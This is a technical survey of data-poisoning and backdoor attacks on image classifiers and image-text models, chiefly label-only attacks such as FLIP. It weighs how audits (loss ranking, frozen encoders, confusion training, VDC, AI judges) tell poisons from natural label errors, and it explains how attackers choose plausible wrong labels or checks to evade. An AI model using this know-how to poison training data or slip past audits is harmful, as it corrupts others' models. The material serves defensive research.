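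Label-only attacks have no visible trigger, but their labels can be just as strange. Dey and Islam counted the original and new classes of the 1,500 labels that FLIP changed in each attack. In the attack that turns trucks into deer, 1,297 of the changed labels were on trucks and 1,209 of the new labels were "deer". In the attack that turns dogs into cats, 1,416 were on dogs and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat". The second attack looks much more natural, at least when each image is judged on its own.

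Dawson and Polikar (2021), in *Rethinking Noisy Label Models*, describe an adversary whose wrong labels are meant to be plausible. Several labelers each label a separate part of the dataset, so every image gets only one label. If $f_j(x)_k$ is how likely labeler $j$ thinks it is that image $x$ belongs to class $k$, honest and adversarial labelers in their experiments answer as follows:

$$\hat y_{\text{honest}}=\arg\max_k f_j(x)_k,\qquad \hat y_{\text{adversary}}=\text{the class with the second-highest } f_j(x)_k$$

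An honest labeler gives their best guess, which is sometimes wrong, while an adversary gives their second-best guess, which for a dog might be "cat". An adversary who misjudges the image can give the right label by accident.

Each of these wrong labels resembles a natural error, but the adversary makes far more of them than an honest labeler does. Dawson and Polikar simulated the labelers with neural networks. On MNIST, the honest ones were wrong about 7.6% of the time, while an equally skilled adversary would be wrong on most images. A developer who knows who labeled each image can use this difference, and Dawson and Polikar's filter relies on it. This difference would help less against an adversary who labels most images correctly and deliberately mislabels a few.

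This adversary also wants to lower the model's overall accuracy, so it has no target class. A backdoor attacker usually needs one, and the second-best guess for a truck is seldom "deer". The attacker can choose two classes that people confuse, such as dogs and cats, but a backdoor that only makes the model classify dogs as cats may be of little use.

Some attackers don't try to make their mislabels look natural. *BadLabel* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) compares ordinary label noise with labels chosen to damage a classifier as much as possible. The damaging labels form clusters far from any class boundary, whereas natural-looking errors lie near the boundary between two classes, where images are ambiguous. The damaging labels also mix up different classes than the other kinds of noise do. A person would probably find them absurd, although they were designed to be hard for software to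 separate from correct labels.

### Images that would look ordinary under another label

Dey and Islam measured how often a wrong label could blend in on CIFAR-10. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of classes, they counted the training images from the first class that would still look ordinary among the images most similar to them if they were labeled as the second. They judged similarity with a frozen encoder, a model trained beforehand without the CIFAR-10 labels.

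| True class → wrong label | Images that would look ordinary | Share of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Dog → cat | 265 | 5.3% |
| Truck → automobile | 83 | 1.7% |
| Cat → dog | 82 | 1.6% |
| Automobile → truck | 72 | 1.4% |
| Truck → deer | 0 | 0% |

These are the four pairs with the highest counts and the pair from the best-known FLIP attack. The fifth-highest count is only 43, and 29 of the 90 pairs have a count of zero. People also confuse the top four pairs, so the software's results roughly match the crowd workers' on which mistakes are plausible.

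Even for dogs and cats, about 95% of the images would look out of place if mislabeled. FLIP changes the labels of more than 1,400 dogs, over five times as many as the 265 that would blend in. The number that would blend in could be higher, because the counts assume that all the neighboring images have correct labels. When an attack changes many labels in the same area, some of the neighbors have wrong labels too.

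The counts are weak evidence about other datasets, because the encoder was trained on web photos much like those in CIFAR-10 and might work less well on medical scans or satellite images. Dey and Islam also tested an attack on only one of the 29 pairs with a count of zero, so they have little evidence that a zero makes a pair safe.

An image may be ordinary by the encoder's measure but still obviously a dog to a person, and the reverse can also happen. The counts are best read as a rough measure of the room for plausible wrong labels, which is small on CIFAR-10.

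### Counting wrong labels in each class

A reviewer who can't tell a poisoned sample from a natural error can still count the wrong labels in each class. If CIFAR-10's training set has 270 natural errors, each of the ten labels is wrong 27 times on average. An attacker who adds 100 wrong "deer" labels would raise that label's count to about 127.

This requires finding some of the wrong labels, but not all of them. The table assumes that an audit finds natural errors and poisons equally often and flags no correct labels.

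| Share of wrong labels found | Found in an ordinary class | In the target class, 20 poisons | In the target class, 100 poisons | In the target class, FLIP's 1,209 "deer" labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 | 47 | 127 | 1,236 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 | 25 | 247 |
| 5% | 1 | 2 | 6 | 62 |

An audit that finds a fifth of the wrong labels would find 25 in the "deer" class and about 5 in each of the others, a difference very unlikely to arise by chance. If there were only 20 poisons, the difference could easily be due to some classes being harder to label than others.

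False alarms make the comparison less clear. The professional labelers in the trial by Zeng and colleagues also rejected about 9% of clean images, which would be around 450 per CIFAR-10 class. In total, they would flag roughly 480 images in an ordinary class and 570 in the target class. The difference of 90 is too large to be chance if every class is equally hard, but small, blurry photos of deer may cause more false alarms than photos of ships.

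Sorting by true class as well makes the attack easier to see. If 270 natural errors were spread evenly over the 90 pairs of classes, each pair would have three. The standard attack would add about ten trucks labeled "deer", a pair that people hardly ever confuse. FLIP would add more than a thousand.

On ImageNet, the same calculation favors the attacker. If 12% of the training labels are wrong, each of the 1,000 classes has on average about 150 wrong labels among roughly 1,200 images. An attacker who adds 100 to one class would raise its share of wrong labels from about 12% to 19%. This increase would not stand out, because error rates differ so much between classes. In the validation set, 32% of the "mink" labels and 98% of the "black-footed ferret" labels were wrong.

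But the attacker can't keep the same proportion of poisons as on CIFAR-10, because that would put about 2,500 poisons in one class and triple its size.

The true classes of the mislabeled images might still reveal an attack on ImageNet. Most photos wrongly labeled "black-footed ferret" show pet ferrets, whereas 100 randomly chosen poisons would show close to 100 different things. But ImageNet's labels started as search terms, and image searches also return unrelated pictures, so a few dozen unrelated images in a class wouldn't prove an attack.

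### Why the size of a class reveals little

Counting the images with each label would be much easier than checking whether the labels are right. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) considered this defense for face recognition, where each class is a person. Their attacks added between 5 and about 1,150 poisons to some 600,000 training photos, and all the poisons in each attack had the same target label. They found that the clean data already had far more photos of some people than of others, so a few extra photos with the target label would not be noticeable.

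CIFAR-10 is an exception because it has exactly 5,000 training images per class. After the standard attack with 100 poisons, about 5,090 images would be labeled "deer" and about 4,990 would have each of the other labels. A defender who knew that the classes were supposed to be equal would detect the attack from the label counts alone.

Few developers are guaranteed balanced classes, and even honest annotators can unbalance them. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, but the crowd workers in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* used the label "man" at least 750 times and "streetcar" only about 200 times. An attacker who added a hundred labels to a class would change its count by less than either of these deviations.

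### Formal models of noise and attack

Learning theory has precise definitions for wrong labels of different origins. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) surveys them for problems with two classes, 0 and 1. Below, $x$ is an example, $c(x)$ is its true label and $\tilde y$ is its label in the dataset.

Under random classification noise, every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being wrong:

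$$\Pr(\tilde y\neq c(x))=\eta<\tfrac12$$

Class-conditional noise, the kind that confident learning assumes, has a separate rate for each true class:

$$\Pr(\tilde y=1\mid c(x)=0)=\eta_-,\qquad \Pr(\tilde y=0\mid c(x)=1)=\eta_+,\qquad \eta_-+\eta_+<1$$

Massart noise is a more realistic model in which each example has its own error rate $\eta(x)$, always below one half, so blurry photos can be mislabeled more often than sharp ones.

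Under malicious classification noise, an adversary gets access to each label with probability $\eta$. The adversary then chooses whether to change the label and can take earlier examples into account. In the stronger malicious noise model, the adversary can replace the example itself as well as its label.

The combined model, classification and malicious noise, comes closest to a dataset with both accidents and attacks. If $\eta$ is the chance of an accidental error and $\beta$ is the smaller chance that the adversary takes over, the learner receives

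$$\begin{cases}(x,\,c(x)) & \text{with probability } 1-\eta-\beta\\ (x,\,1-c(x)) & \text{with probability } \eta\\ \text{any example and label the adversary wants} & \text{with probability } \beta\end{cases}$$

Diochnos knows of little work on other such hybrids. Some models leave out accidental errors. In *Semi-verified PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2021), each item goes to a random worker who is either adversarial or perfect, so every wrong label is deliberate and the argument from natural errors can't be made.

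Diochnos distinguishes noise from poisoning by how the examples to corrupt are chosen. Under noise, even malicious noise, they are chosen at random, whereas a poisoning attacker chooses them, up to a fixed budget of changes. A dishonest crowd worker who can mislabel only the images the platform happens to send is therefore closer to malicious noise, while a labeling company that sees the whole dataset can carry out a poisoning attack.

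The choice of examples can matter more than the number of wrong labels. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is $R$. Under random noise, it disagrees with this share of the labels in the dataset:

$$\eta+R(1-2\eta)$$

At a noise rate of 12%, a perfect classifier disagrees with 12% of the labels and one with a 5% error rate disagrees with 15.8%. The better classifier fits the data better, so with enough examples, a learner that picks the best fit will find a good classifier. This remains possible under malicious classification noise at any rate below one half.

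An attacker who chooses which examples to mislabel can do much more harm with far fewer wrong labels. Diochnos gives an example with a simple family of classifiers in which changing slightly more than 2.5% of the labels is enough to cause a 5% error rate. The attacker changes just over half of the labels in one part of the data, so the wrong answer fits that part better. The same number of accidental errors, scattered over the whole dataset, would do almost no harm. Wrong labels that achieve an attacker's goal are therefore likely to be more concentrated than natural errors, and counting by class or by pair of classes can detect this concentration.

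### When the data cannot settle which label is wrong

Sometimes an audit cannot detect even a concentrated attack. Diochnos gives a proof of Kearns and Li's classic result that no learner can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$ if the malicious noise rate is $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ or higher. For an error rate of 5%, the noise limit is about 4.8%, or 1 example in 21.

The proof constructs two possible truths that produce the same data. Suppose 5% of the photos in a dataset show a certain snake, and the only open question is whether it is a horned viper or a sidewinder. The adversary replaces 1 example in 21 with a photo of the snake under the wrong name. The correctly labeled photos of the snake now also make up 1 example in 21, because 5% of the remaining 20/21 is 1/21. Whichever name is right, the snake photos are split evenly between the two names, so no one can tell from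 the dataset alone which half is mislabeled.

A biologist could immediately tell which labels are false, but the proof covers only what someone can learn from the data. It also requires as many false labels as true ones for the same kind of image. A dataset with 100 trucks labeled "deer" and 4,900 labeled "truck" is far from meeting that condition.

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that, without assumptions about what good data looks like, a trigger is just another feature of the data, like a background or a hat. Many defenses treat poisons as outliers, an idea from robust statistics. Robust statistics can separate bad data from good because it assumes something about the good data, for example that it follows a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of natural images.

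They support this with two kinds of example:

- They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat photos in ImageNet's training set. A model trained on these photos was more likely to predict "cat" when someone in another photo, or something else in it, wore a hat. Real photos of cats in hats could have had the same effect.
- Some triggers need no attack. Adding a tennis ball to a photo can make an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to predict "deer".

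Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defense has to assume something about the data or the attack, and that each assumption can fail.

| What a defense assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisons form a separate group inside the trained model | The attacker knows the defense and prevents this |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The trigger is a hat |
| Poisons don't help the model classify clean images | The poisons have correct labels |
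| The model can rely on features that many clean images share | Rare features matter for accuracy |

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) support the general conclusion in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They prove that no method can detect every backdoor without knowing something about the attacker, unless the data can take only a very small number of values. They add that detection can still work in specific situations.

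The argument is weaker for mislabeled poisons, because none of the examples involves an image whose label contradicts what it shows. The cats in hats are still labeled "cat", so this is a clean-label attack, and tennis balls and antlers also appear mostly in correctly labeled photos. When a label does contradict its image, a defender can rely on the simple assumption that labels should match their images, which people can check without any theory of how images are distributed.

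A truck labeled "deer" by accident and the same truck labeled "deer" on purpose are identical entries in the dataset, so no improvement in detection can distinguish a single label-only poison from a natural error. A hundred such trucks would be hard to explain as accidents, but that judgment assumes that people rarely confuse trucks with deer.

Natural errors can also resemble a whole attack. In ImageNet, pet ferrets labeled "black-footed ferret" share a visible feature and a wrong label, as poisons with a trigger do, and a model will learn to associate the feature with the label. Someone unfamiliar with ferrets or ImageNet's history could reasonably suspect an attacker.

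Khaddaj and colleagues propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure strength by how much one more training image with the feature changes the model's output on other images that have it:

$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

Here $g_\phi(k)$ is the average output on images with feature $\phi$ when $k$ training images contain it. They estimated it for a red square in 1% of CIFAR-10's training images by training 100,000 models on random halves of the data. They argue that if some natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to prefer removing the trigger. But a defender looking for an attacker does have a reason, since removing every image of a tennis ball would damage the dataset and leave the poisons in place. The definition also doesn't fit label-only attacks,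 in which no training image contains the trigger.

### Natural backdoors

Backdoors that nobody planted seem to be common. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) looked for natural counterparts to 20 kinds of attack and found them for most. It found 315 natural backdoors in 56 ordinary models from the internet. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) looks in the training data instead, searching existing image collections for objects that often appear together. A kind of object that often appears in photos of several others can act as a trigger.

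This makes it harder to test finished models for poisoning. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research program on detecting backdoored models, warns that a detector could mistake a natural weakness for an attack. It hypothesizes that detectors will raise more false alarms when clean models have more natural weaknesses. A backdoor in a model is therefore weak evidence of poisoning unless someone can trace it to suspicious training data.

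In *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) studied CC3M, a collection of about three million captioned images from the web. They used a model to rank the images by how unusual they were, then checked the top of the list by eye. Many were nearly identical pictures of a birthday cake with number-shaped candles, all with the same caption. These 798 images made up about 0.03% of the dataset, a larger share than the 0.01% with which deliberate attacks on this type of model can succeed.

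To test whether the cakes acted as a backdoor, Huang and colleagues used software to search for a pattern that would make a model choose the cake caption. When they added the patterns it found to ImageNet photos, the attack success rate was 92% on their own model and 99% on a public model trained on a larger, related dataset. The software might also find such patterns for other captions, so these rates alone don't prove that the repeated cakes were the cause.

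The cake images look like an attack in every way except that their caption is correct. They are good evidence that repetition can occur without an attack, but they don't show that a large group of identical wrong labels can.

The same search found a closer resemblance in CC3M, where some links now lead to a picture with the words "this image is no longer available", while the original captions remain in the dataset. These natural label errors all share a visible pattern, and they arise in much the same way as the expired-domain attack by Carlini and colleagues. Complete mismatches between image and caption are thus ordinary in web data. But the captions of the missing images are all different, whereas an attacker who wants a particular target would need many of the replaced images to have captions about the same thing.

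## What automated label checks catch

Software can check far more labels than people can, usually by ranking images by how suspicious their labels look. A poisoned image can escape this kind of check in two ways. It may rank high, but among so many natural errors and odd images that nobody picks it out. Or it may rank low because the model used for the check has learned from the poisoned labels to classify that truck as a deer.

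When natural label errors crowd the list of flagged samples, a patient reviewer can still reach the poison by reading further. If the model has learned the poison, reading further hardly helps, and the defender needs a different model. Turner and colleagues avoided this problem in their loss-ranking experiment because their classifier was trained only on clean images. A defender without clean images has to train on the data being checked or use a model from elsewhere.

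### Crowded lists of suspects

Guo ran 66 classifiers, all trained with ImageNet labels, on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. All 66 disagreed with the label on 1,892 images. About 61% of these labels were wrong, compared with 11.1% in the whole set. Another 26% of the 1,892 images had a correct label but showed several labeled objects.

That result is more useful for fixing ImageNet than for finding an attacker. Suppose an attacker had mislabeled 100 more images so badly that all 66 classifiers rejected their labels. Those images would make up about 5% of the list, and a reviewer would find roughly 11 natural errors for every poison. A longer list would add more natural errors, since this one contains only about a fifth of the wrong labels in the validation set.

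The same hundred poisons would stand out on CIFAR-10, where the strictest lists from Guo's most accurate classifiers contained only 13 to 36 test images, about half of them mislabeled.

### How a model learns the poison

Suppose a defender trains a classifier on CIFAR-10 with 100 poisons, each a photo with black-and-white patches in the corners and the label "deer", and then looks for labels with a high loss. During training, the following happens:

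1. At first the classifier knows nothing, so almost every label has a high loss.
2. The patches look the same in every poison and always come with the label "deer". By linking the patches to "deer", the classifier can lower its loss on all the poisons at once.
3. Real deer and real trucks vary in shape, color and background, so the classifier needs longer to learn them.
4. Once the link exists, the classifier gives "deer" a high probability for a truck with patches. At a probability of 99%, the loss is only about 0.01, compared with 4.6 at 1%.
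5. The defender sorts the images by loss and finds the poisoned trucks near the bottom, among the most ordinary images.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured how quickly this happens. They poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10's training images with nine attacks, some of them clean-label, and tracked the average loss on the poisoned and clean images. In all nine, the loss fell much faster on the poisons during the first few passes through the data, and in six it was almost zero after two passes. The drop was slower with fewer poisons, so an attack that alters 0.2% of the images would probably take longer to learn.

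Confident learning can miss poison samples even though it checks each label against the prediction of a model that wasn't trained on that sample. This check works well for isolated mistakes. If one frog is labeled "cat", a model trained without that image will probably predict "frog". But a model trained without a particular poison has still trained on others. If a dataset with 100 poisons labeled "deer" is split into four parts, each model trains on about 75 of them, roughly the number that made the standard attack very successful for Turner and colleagues. The model then predicts "deer" for the remaining 25, so the check doesn't flag them.

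Natural errors can spread in the same way if they follow a pattern. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* compares models on relabeled ImageNet photos that have exactly one valid class. EVA-02, a classifier trained on ImageNet, named the right class for 96% of the photos whose original label was correct, but only 27% of those whose original label was wrong. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, scored 86% and 38%. Mislabeled photos are probably harder to recognize, which would lower both models' scores. But EVA-02 beat GPT-4o on the correctly labeled photos and did worse on the mislabeled ones, so it had probably learned some of ImageNet's mistakes.

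If poisons have unusually low losses, a defender could try deleting the images with the lowest loss instead. Li, Koren and colleagues found that this doesn't work well either. Some poisons can have a high loss even when the average is low, and a few attacks succeed with only 50 or 100 poisons, so the ones left behind may be enough for the attack to work. After about 20 passes over the training data, many clean images also have a low loss.

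One method detects poisoned images by changing how the model is trained. Whenever the loss on an image falls below 0.5, the method pushes it back up. Clean images stay near that level, but many poisoned images fall below it anyway because the model learns them quickly. The method then sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss as suspects.

A model learns poison samples with a trigger early in training and isolated natural label errors late, if at all. A check that flags high-loss samples therefore tends to find the natural errors and miss the poisons, while a check that flags low-loss samples tends to do the opposite.

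Label-only poisons differ because their images contain no trigger for a model to learn quickly. Li, Koren and colleagues did not test them. A model can still fit the wrong labels if it trains long enough, and Dey and Islam measured how this affects a label audit.

### One neighbor check on three kinds of features

Dey and Islam used FLIP to change 1,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training labels, mostly from "dog" to "cat" in one attack and from "truck" to "deer" in another. They then applied the same check to different descriptions of the images, scoring each image by the share of its 20 most similar images that had a different label.

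What counts as similar depends on the features, the list of numbers that a model computes from each image. Dey and Islam compared three main sources:

- **The poisoned model.** They trained an ordinary classifier on the dataset with the 1,500 wrong labels and used the features from just before its final prediction.
- **A frozen encoder.** DINOv2, a public model trained on images without labels, had never seen any CIFAR-10 label, right or wrong.
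- **A clean-label control.** They trained the same classifier again, this time on the original labels.

The control is meant to show whether the classifier's features work poorly for this task in general or only after training on wrong labels. No defender could use it, since anyone who has the original labels doesn't need to look for changed ones.

To compare the results, Dey and Islam use AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It has a simple meaning. Pick one poison and one other image at random. AUROC is the probability that the poison has the higher suspicion score, with ties counting as half:

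$$\text{AUROC}=\Pr(s_{\text{poison}}>s_{\text{other}})+\tfrac12\Pr(s_{\text{poison}}=s_{\text{other}})$$

A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means every poison ranks above every other image. The last column of the table gives the dog attack results as a number of images.

| Features | AUROC | Other images ranked above a poison, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned model | 0.546 | About 22,000 |
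| Frozen encoder | 0.967 | About 1,600 |
| Clean-label control | 0.995 | About 240 |

The check was nearly useless when it used the poisoned model's features. To fit the wrong labels, the model had to give many of the relabeled dogs features like those of other images labeled "cat". These dogs' neighbors were then also labeled "cat", so the check did not flag the dogs. Jha and colleagues had already observed in their analysis of FLIP that the relabeled images drift toward the target class during training.

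Because the encoder was frozen, most of these dog images stayed among other dogs in its feature space, where the label "cat" stood out. The control did even better, so classifier features are very good at exposing wrong labels as long as the classifier hasn't learned from those labels.

Abbasi and colleagues write that dirty-label poisons are naturally vulnerable to defenses that check whether labels match images, especially when the wrong labels produce an obvious mismatch in the features. The experiment shows that this mismatch depends on where the features come from. It had almost disappeared in features from a model trained on the dataset itself, which is the most convenient source.

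### How many clean images the checks delete

AUROC can make a check look better than it is. A check with an AUROC of 0.967 still ranked 1,600 other images as more suspicious than the average poison, more than the total of 1,500 poisons. For a defender who plans to delete the suspects, the number of clean images deleted with them is a more useful figure.

The cheapest check sorts the images by the poisoned model's own loss. Dey and Islam compared it with three published defenses that search the poisoned model's features for unusual groups or directions, and with a check based on class averages. This last check averages the frozen encoder's features over all images with the same label, then measures how much closer an image is to some other average than to its own:

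$$\text{score}=\max_{c}\,\text{sim}(x,m_c)-\text{sim}(x,m_{\text{given}})$$

Here $x$ is the image's feature vector, $m_c$ is the average for label $c$, $m_{\text{given}}$ is the average for the image's label in the dataset, and "sim" measures how similar two vectors are. The poisons also affect the averages. After the dog attack, about 23% of the images labeled "cat" are poisons. To limit their influence, the best version of the check drops the 20% of images furthest from each average, then recalculates it.

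The table gives the number of clean images that each method deletes in order to catch 90% of the poisons, or 1,350.

| Check | Features or loss from | Truck attack | Dog attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| High loss | Poisoned model | 14,382 | 29,393 |
| Spectral signatures | Poisoned model | 11,145 | Never reached 90% |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned model | 8,630 | 23,617 |
| SPECTRE | Poisoned model | 8,555 | Never reached 90% |
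| Class averages | Frozen encoder | 69 | 2,082 |

In the dog attack, removing 90% of the poisons by sorting images by loss would mean deleting well over half of the dataset. Deleting images at random would remove 43,650 clean ones to reach the same target, so the loss contains some information, but not much. Spectral signatures and SPECTRE missed the 90% target even after deleting half of every class.

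When the check used class averages, 95% of the images it deleted in the truck attack were poisons, compared with 39% in the dog attack, probably because the encoder gives many dogs and cats similar embeddings. A larger version of the encoder made detection more accurate in both attacks, with the bigger improvement in the dog attack.

The 90% mark is useful for comparing methods, but a defender wouldn't know when they had reached it. With a cutoff that a defender could set, the audit caught 91.3% of the poisons in the truck attack and 67.7% in the dog attack. The encoder also had an advantage on this dataset. Dey and Islam classified CIFAR-10 images by their nearest neighbors in its features with 96.3% accuracy.

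Poisoned labels can still affect detection when the features come from a borrowed encoder. Dey and Islam also ran confident learning, which trained a classifier on the frozen features using the dataset's labels. In the dog attack, its AUROC was slightly higher than that of the class averages, 0.959 against 0.951. But its average precision, which gives more weight to the top of the list, was less than half as high, at 0.353 against 0.727. Someone who compared only AUROC would have chosen the method that put far fewer poisons near the top, where a reviewer would look. The classifier may have learned to label some dogs as cats because its training data included more than 1,400 such examples.

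An attacker who knows which check a defender uses can also choose wrong labels that this check is likely to miss.

### Natural errors counted as false alarms

All of these figures treat the original CIFAR-10 labels as correct. If an audit deletes an image of a frog that was labeled "cat" in the original dataset, the experiment counts it as a clean image lost, even though the dataset is better without it.

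Natural label errors could matter for the 69 images in the truck attack, because an audit that finds mislabeled trucks should also find some of the 100 to 250 natural errors the training set probably contains. Natural errors can explain only a small part of the 2,082 images in the dog attack.

On a noisier dataset with 6,000 natural errors and 1,500 poisons, an audit that flagged every wrong label and nothing else would have a precision of only 20% if only poisons counted as correct detections. Someone has to check the flagged images by hand to find out whether the other flags are natural errors or correctly labeled images.

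The experiment gives strong evidence about models that learn the poison, but very little about natural errors crowding the list of suspected mislabels, because its 1,500 poisons far outnumber the natural errors, of which there are at most a few hundred. In a dataset as noisy as ImageNet, a frozen encoder would still rank a truck labeled "deer" near the top of the list, but thousands of natural errors could rank as high.

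### Using the trigger to tell poisons from accidents

Activation clustering can work better with a model that has learned the poison. It looks for a separate group of images within each class, without checking whether the labels fit the images. In the dog attack, it reached an AUROC of 0.903 within the target class with the poisoned model's features, but only 0.122 with the frozen encoder's. The encoder had not been trained on the poisoned data, so nothing in its training would have led it to group the poisons separately.

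Methods like this depend on the traces an attack happens to leave. In *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) criticize the usual procedure, in which the defender trains a model normally on the suspicious data and only then searches the model for signs of poisoning. The signs can be weak when there are few poisons, and they can vary between datasets. In their tests on CIFAR-10, activation clustering found every poison in one attack and none in six of the other ten.

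Their alternative, confusion training, makes the traces stronger on purpose:

1. The defender trains a model on the poisoned dataset as usual, so that it learns both the normal classes and the backdoor.
2. Training continues on the same data, together with a small set of clean images that get new, random wrong labels at every step. These images count much more than the rest.
3. The model stops being able to recognize trucks, deer and other ordinary objects. None of the clean images contains the trigger, so nothing disturbs the link between the trigger and the target class.
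4. The defender flags every image whose label the model still predicts.

On CIFAR-10, this method detected between 96% and 100% of the poisons in each of 11 attacks and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean images. The defender needs a few hundred to two thousand images that are free of triggers, but doesn't have to label them.

Confusion training could also largely solve the crowding problem. A frog image mislabeled "cat" contains no trigger that would lead a confused model to predict "cat", so the check should usually not flag it, even though the label is wrong. If that holds, an attacker who uses a trigger can't rely on natural errors to hide the poison samples, however many errors there are.

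Trigger detection is one of the few checks that could tell poisons from accidental label errors, but it would probably not work against label-only poisons. Their images contain no trigger either, and all the attacks that Qi and colleagues tested alter the images.

### Poisons and noisy labels in the same dataset

Most studies test for either poison samples or label errors, but *VDC* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tests for both. Its method, the "versatile data cleanser", asks an AI model questions about each image and compares the answers with the label.

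In VDC, a language model first writes questions whose answer should be "yes" if the label is right. For "airplane", one might be "Is the object designed to fly?" A second model, which can process images, answers these questions and describes the image in general terms. The language model then judges whether each description fits the label. VDC flags the image if fewer than half of the answers match. For CIFAR-10, VDC used four specific questions and two general ones per image.

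Neither model trains on the dataset under audit, so the poisons cannot influence them. The same is true of a frozen encoder, but VDC can also use information from a language model about what a label means.

For the mixed test, Zhu and colleagues poisoned 9% of CIFAR-10's training images and mislabeled another 10% without adding a trigger. The table shows averages over six kinds of trigger. "Bad samples" are poisons and noisy labels combined.

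| Method | Designed to find | Bad samples found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | Noisy labels | 36.33% | 0.66% |
| SimiFeat-V, a vote among similar images | Noisy labels | 75.08% | 4.92% |
| SCAn | Poisons | 46.29% | 1.61% |
| Confusion training | Poisons | 47.26% | 0.60% |
| SPECTRE | Poisons | 25.05% | 23.44% |
| VDC | Both | 99.41% | 2.79% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the specialized methods perform poorly on mixed data, but the combined figure understates how well some of them detect poisons. Poisons made up 9 of every 19 bad samples, so a method that found every poison and no noisy labels would score 47.4%. Confusion training scored almost exactly that, and SCAn came close. When poisons were the only bad samples, confusion training caught about 98% of them and SCAn about 95%. On the mixed data, both were most likely still catching nearly all the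 poisons and missing the noisy labels, which is what someone looking for an attacker would want.

Confident learning seems to have done the reverse, catching noisy labels but missing the poisons. It found 36% of the bad samples, but when Zhu and colleagues removed the samples it flagged and trained a new model, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time. If all the bad samples it found were noise, it caught about 69% of the noisy labels. This is the pattern to expect if the checking model learned the trigger, which it could have done because Zhu and colleagues trained it on the poisoned dataset.

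VDC found nearly all the mislabeled samples because it checks for any mismatch between image and label. For the same reason, it can't distinguish poisoned samples from accidental label errors. A defender using it would get about 9,400 mislabeled samples, a little under half of them poisoned, along with about 1,100 clean images.

VDC's recall stayed just as high with fewer poisons. When Zhu and colleagues planted 450 poisons and added no noise, VDC caught 99.85% of the poisons and flagged 2.72% of the other images, so about one in four flagged images was a poison. With 100 poisons and the same rates, about one in 15 flagged images would be a poison. For the professional labelers in the trial by Zeng and colleagues, it would be only about one in 50.

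### Why synthetic noise makes the test easier

Zhu and colleagues made the noisy labels in these experiments with two simple rules, so the labels are not natural errors. The first rule replaces the correct label with a random other class. The second uses the next class on the list, which in CIFAR-10 relabels automobiles as birds and horses as ships.

People rarely make such mistakes and mostly confuse similar classes. A model that answers questions about an image should easily detect that a horse is not a ship, but it might be less reliable on a pickup truck labeled "automobile" or a blurry dog labeled "cat". VDC's 99% is therefore probably too high for natural errors.

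The poisons were also fairly easy to detect. All of them were labeled "airplane" but showed something else, such as a dog, ship or frog. VDC would probably miss more poisons if an attacker labeled dogs as "cat".

A test with ten dog breeds from ImageNet comes closer to the hard cases. Zhu and colleagues relabeled 40% of the images as another breed. VDC found 97% of the wrong labels when the new breed was random and 92% when it was the next on the list. It also flagged 7.9% of the correctly labeled images, three times the rate on CIFAR-10. Confident learning did far worse, flagging 71% of the correct labels when the new breed was random and 47% when it was the next on the list.

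The choice of model also matters. Zhu and colleagues tried a simpler version with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image fits a short text such as "a photo of a deer". It found only 28% to 52% of the poisons on CIFAR-10, depending on the trigger, but at least 70% on 100 ImageNet classes. Like any method that compares images with labels, neither version can find clean-label poisons.

### AI judges on ImageNet

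Guo's November 2026 study tests newer models on natural errors. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, checked images one at a time to decide whether the given label was correct. For each image, they received the label and up to four alternatives, with a dictionary definition of each. An image counted as mislabeled only if both judges rejected its label.

Guo compared the results of the automated checks with the new ImageNet labels from Volkov and colleagues, except in the last row of the table, where one volunteer checked the labels. Precision and recall here refer to wrong labels in general, because there were no poison samples.

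| Images | Labels that were wrong | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 11% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| ImageNet images that eight classifiers all got wrong | 51% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ImageNet-Hard, images taken from ImageNet | 32% | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| ImageNet-A | 10% | 0.33 | 0.07 |

ImageNet-Hard contains images that CLIP misclassified no matter how they were cropped. About three quarters of the labels that the judges rejected there were wrong, but the judges missed 60% of the wrong labels. ImageNet-A contains photos that an older classifier got wrong, and the judges found only one of the 14 label errors that the volunteer had found there.

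People also disagree about ImageNet labels, so the judges' mistakes only partly explain these low scores. Guo scored an earlier relabeling, ReaL, against the new labels in the same way. On the random images, ReaL had a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.56, so the AI judges found slightly fewer errors than ReaL's human raters but raised far fewer false alarms.

Volkov and colleagues also conclude that AI models cannot yet reliably replace trained annotators, and that people and models do better together than either does alone. They tested GPT-4o, which is much older than Guo's judges, but the recall of the newer models suggests that the conclusion still holds for hard images.

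The judges' recall could be higher on poisons than the 0.40 they achieved on natural errors, but Guo did not test this. Many natural errors in ImageNet involve similar species or overlapping classes, and a truck labeled "deer" should be much easier to spot. If the judges caught nearly all of the obvious poisons and only half of the natural errors, their list of suspects would contain fewer natural errors than one from a perfect audit.

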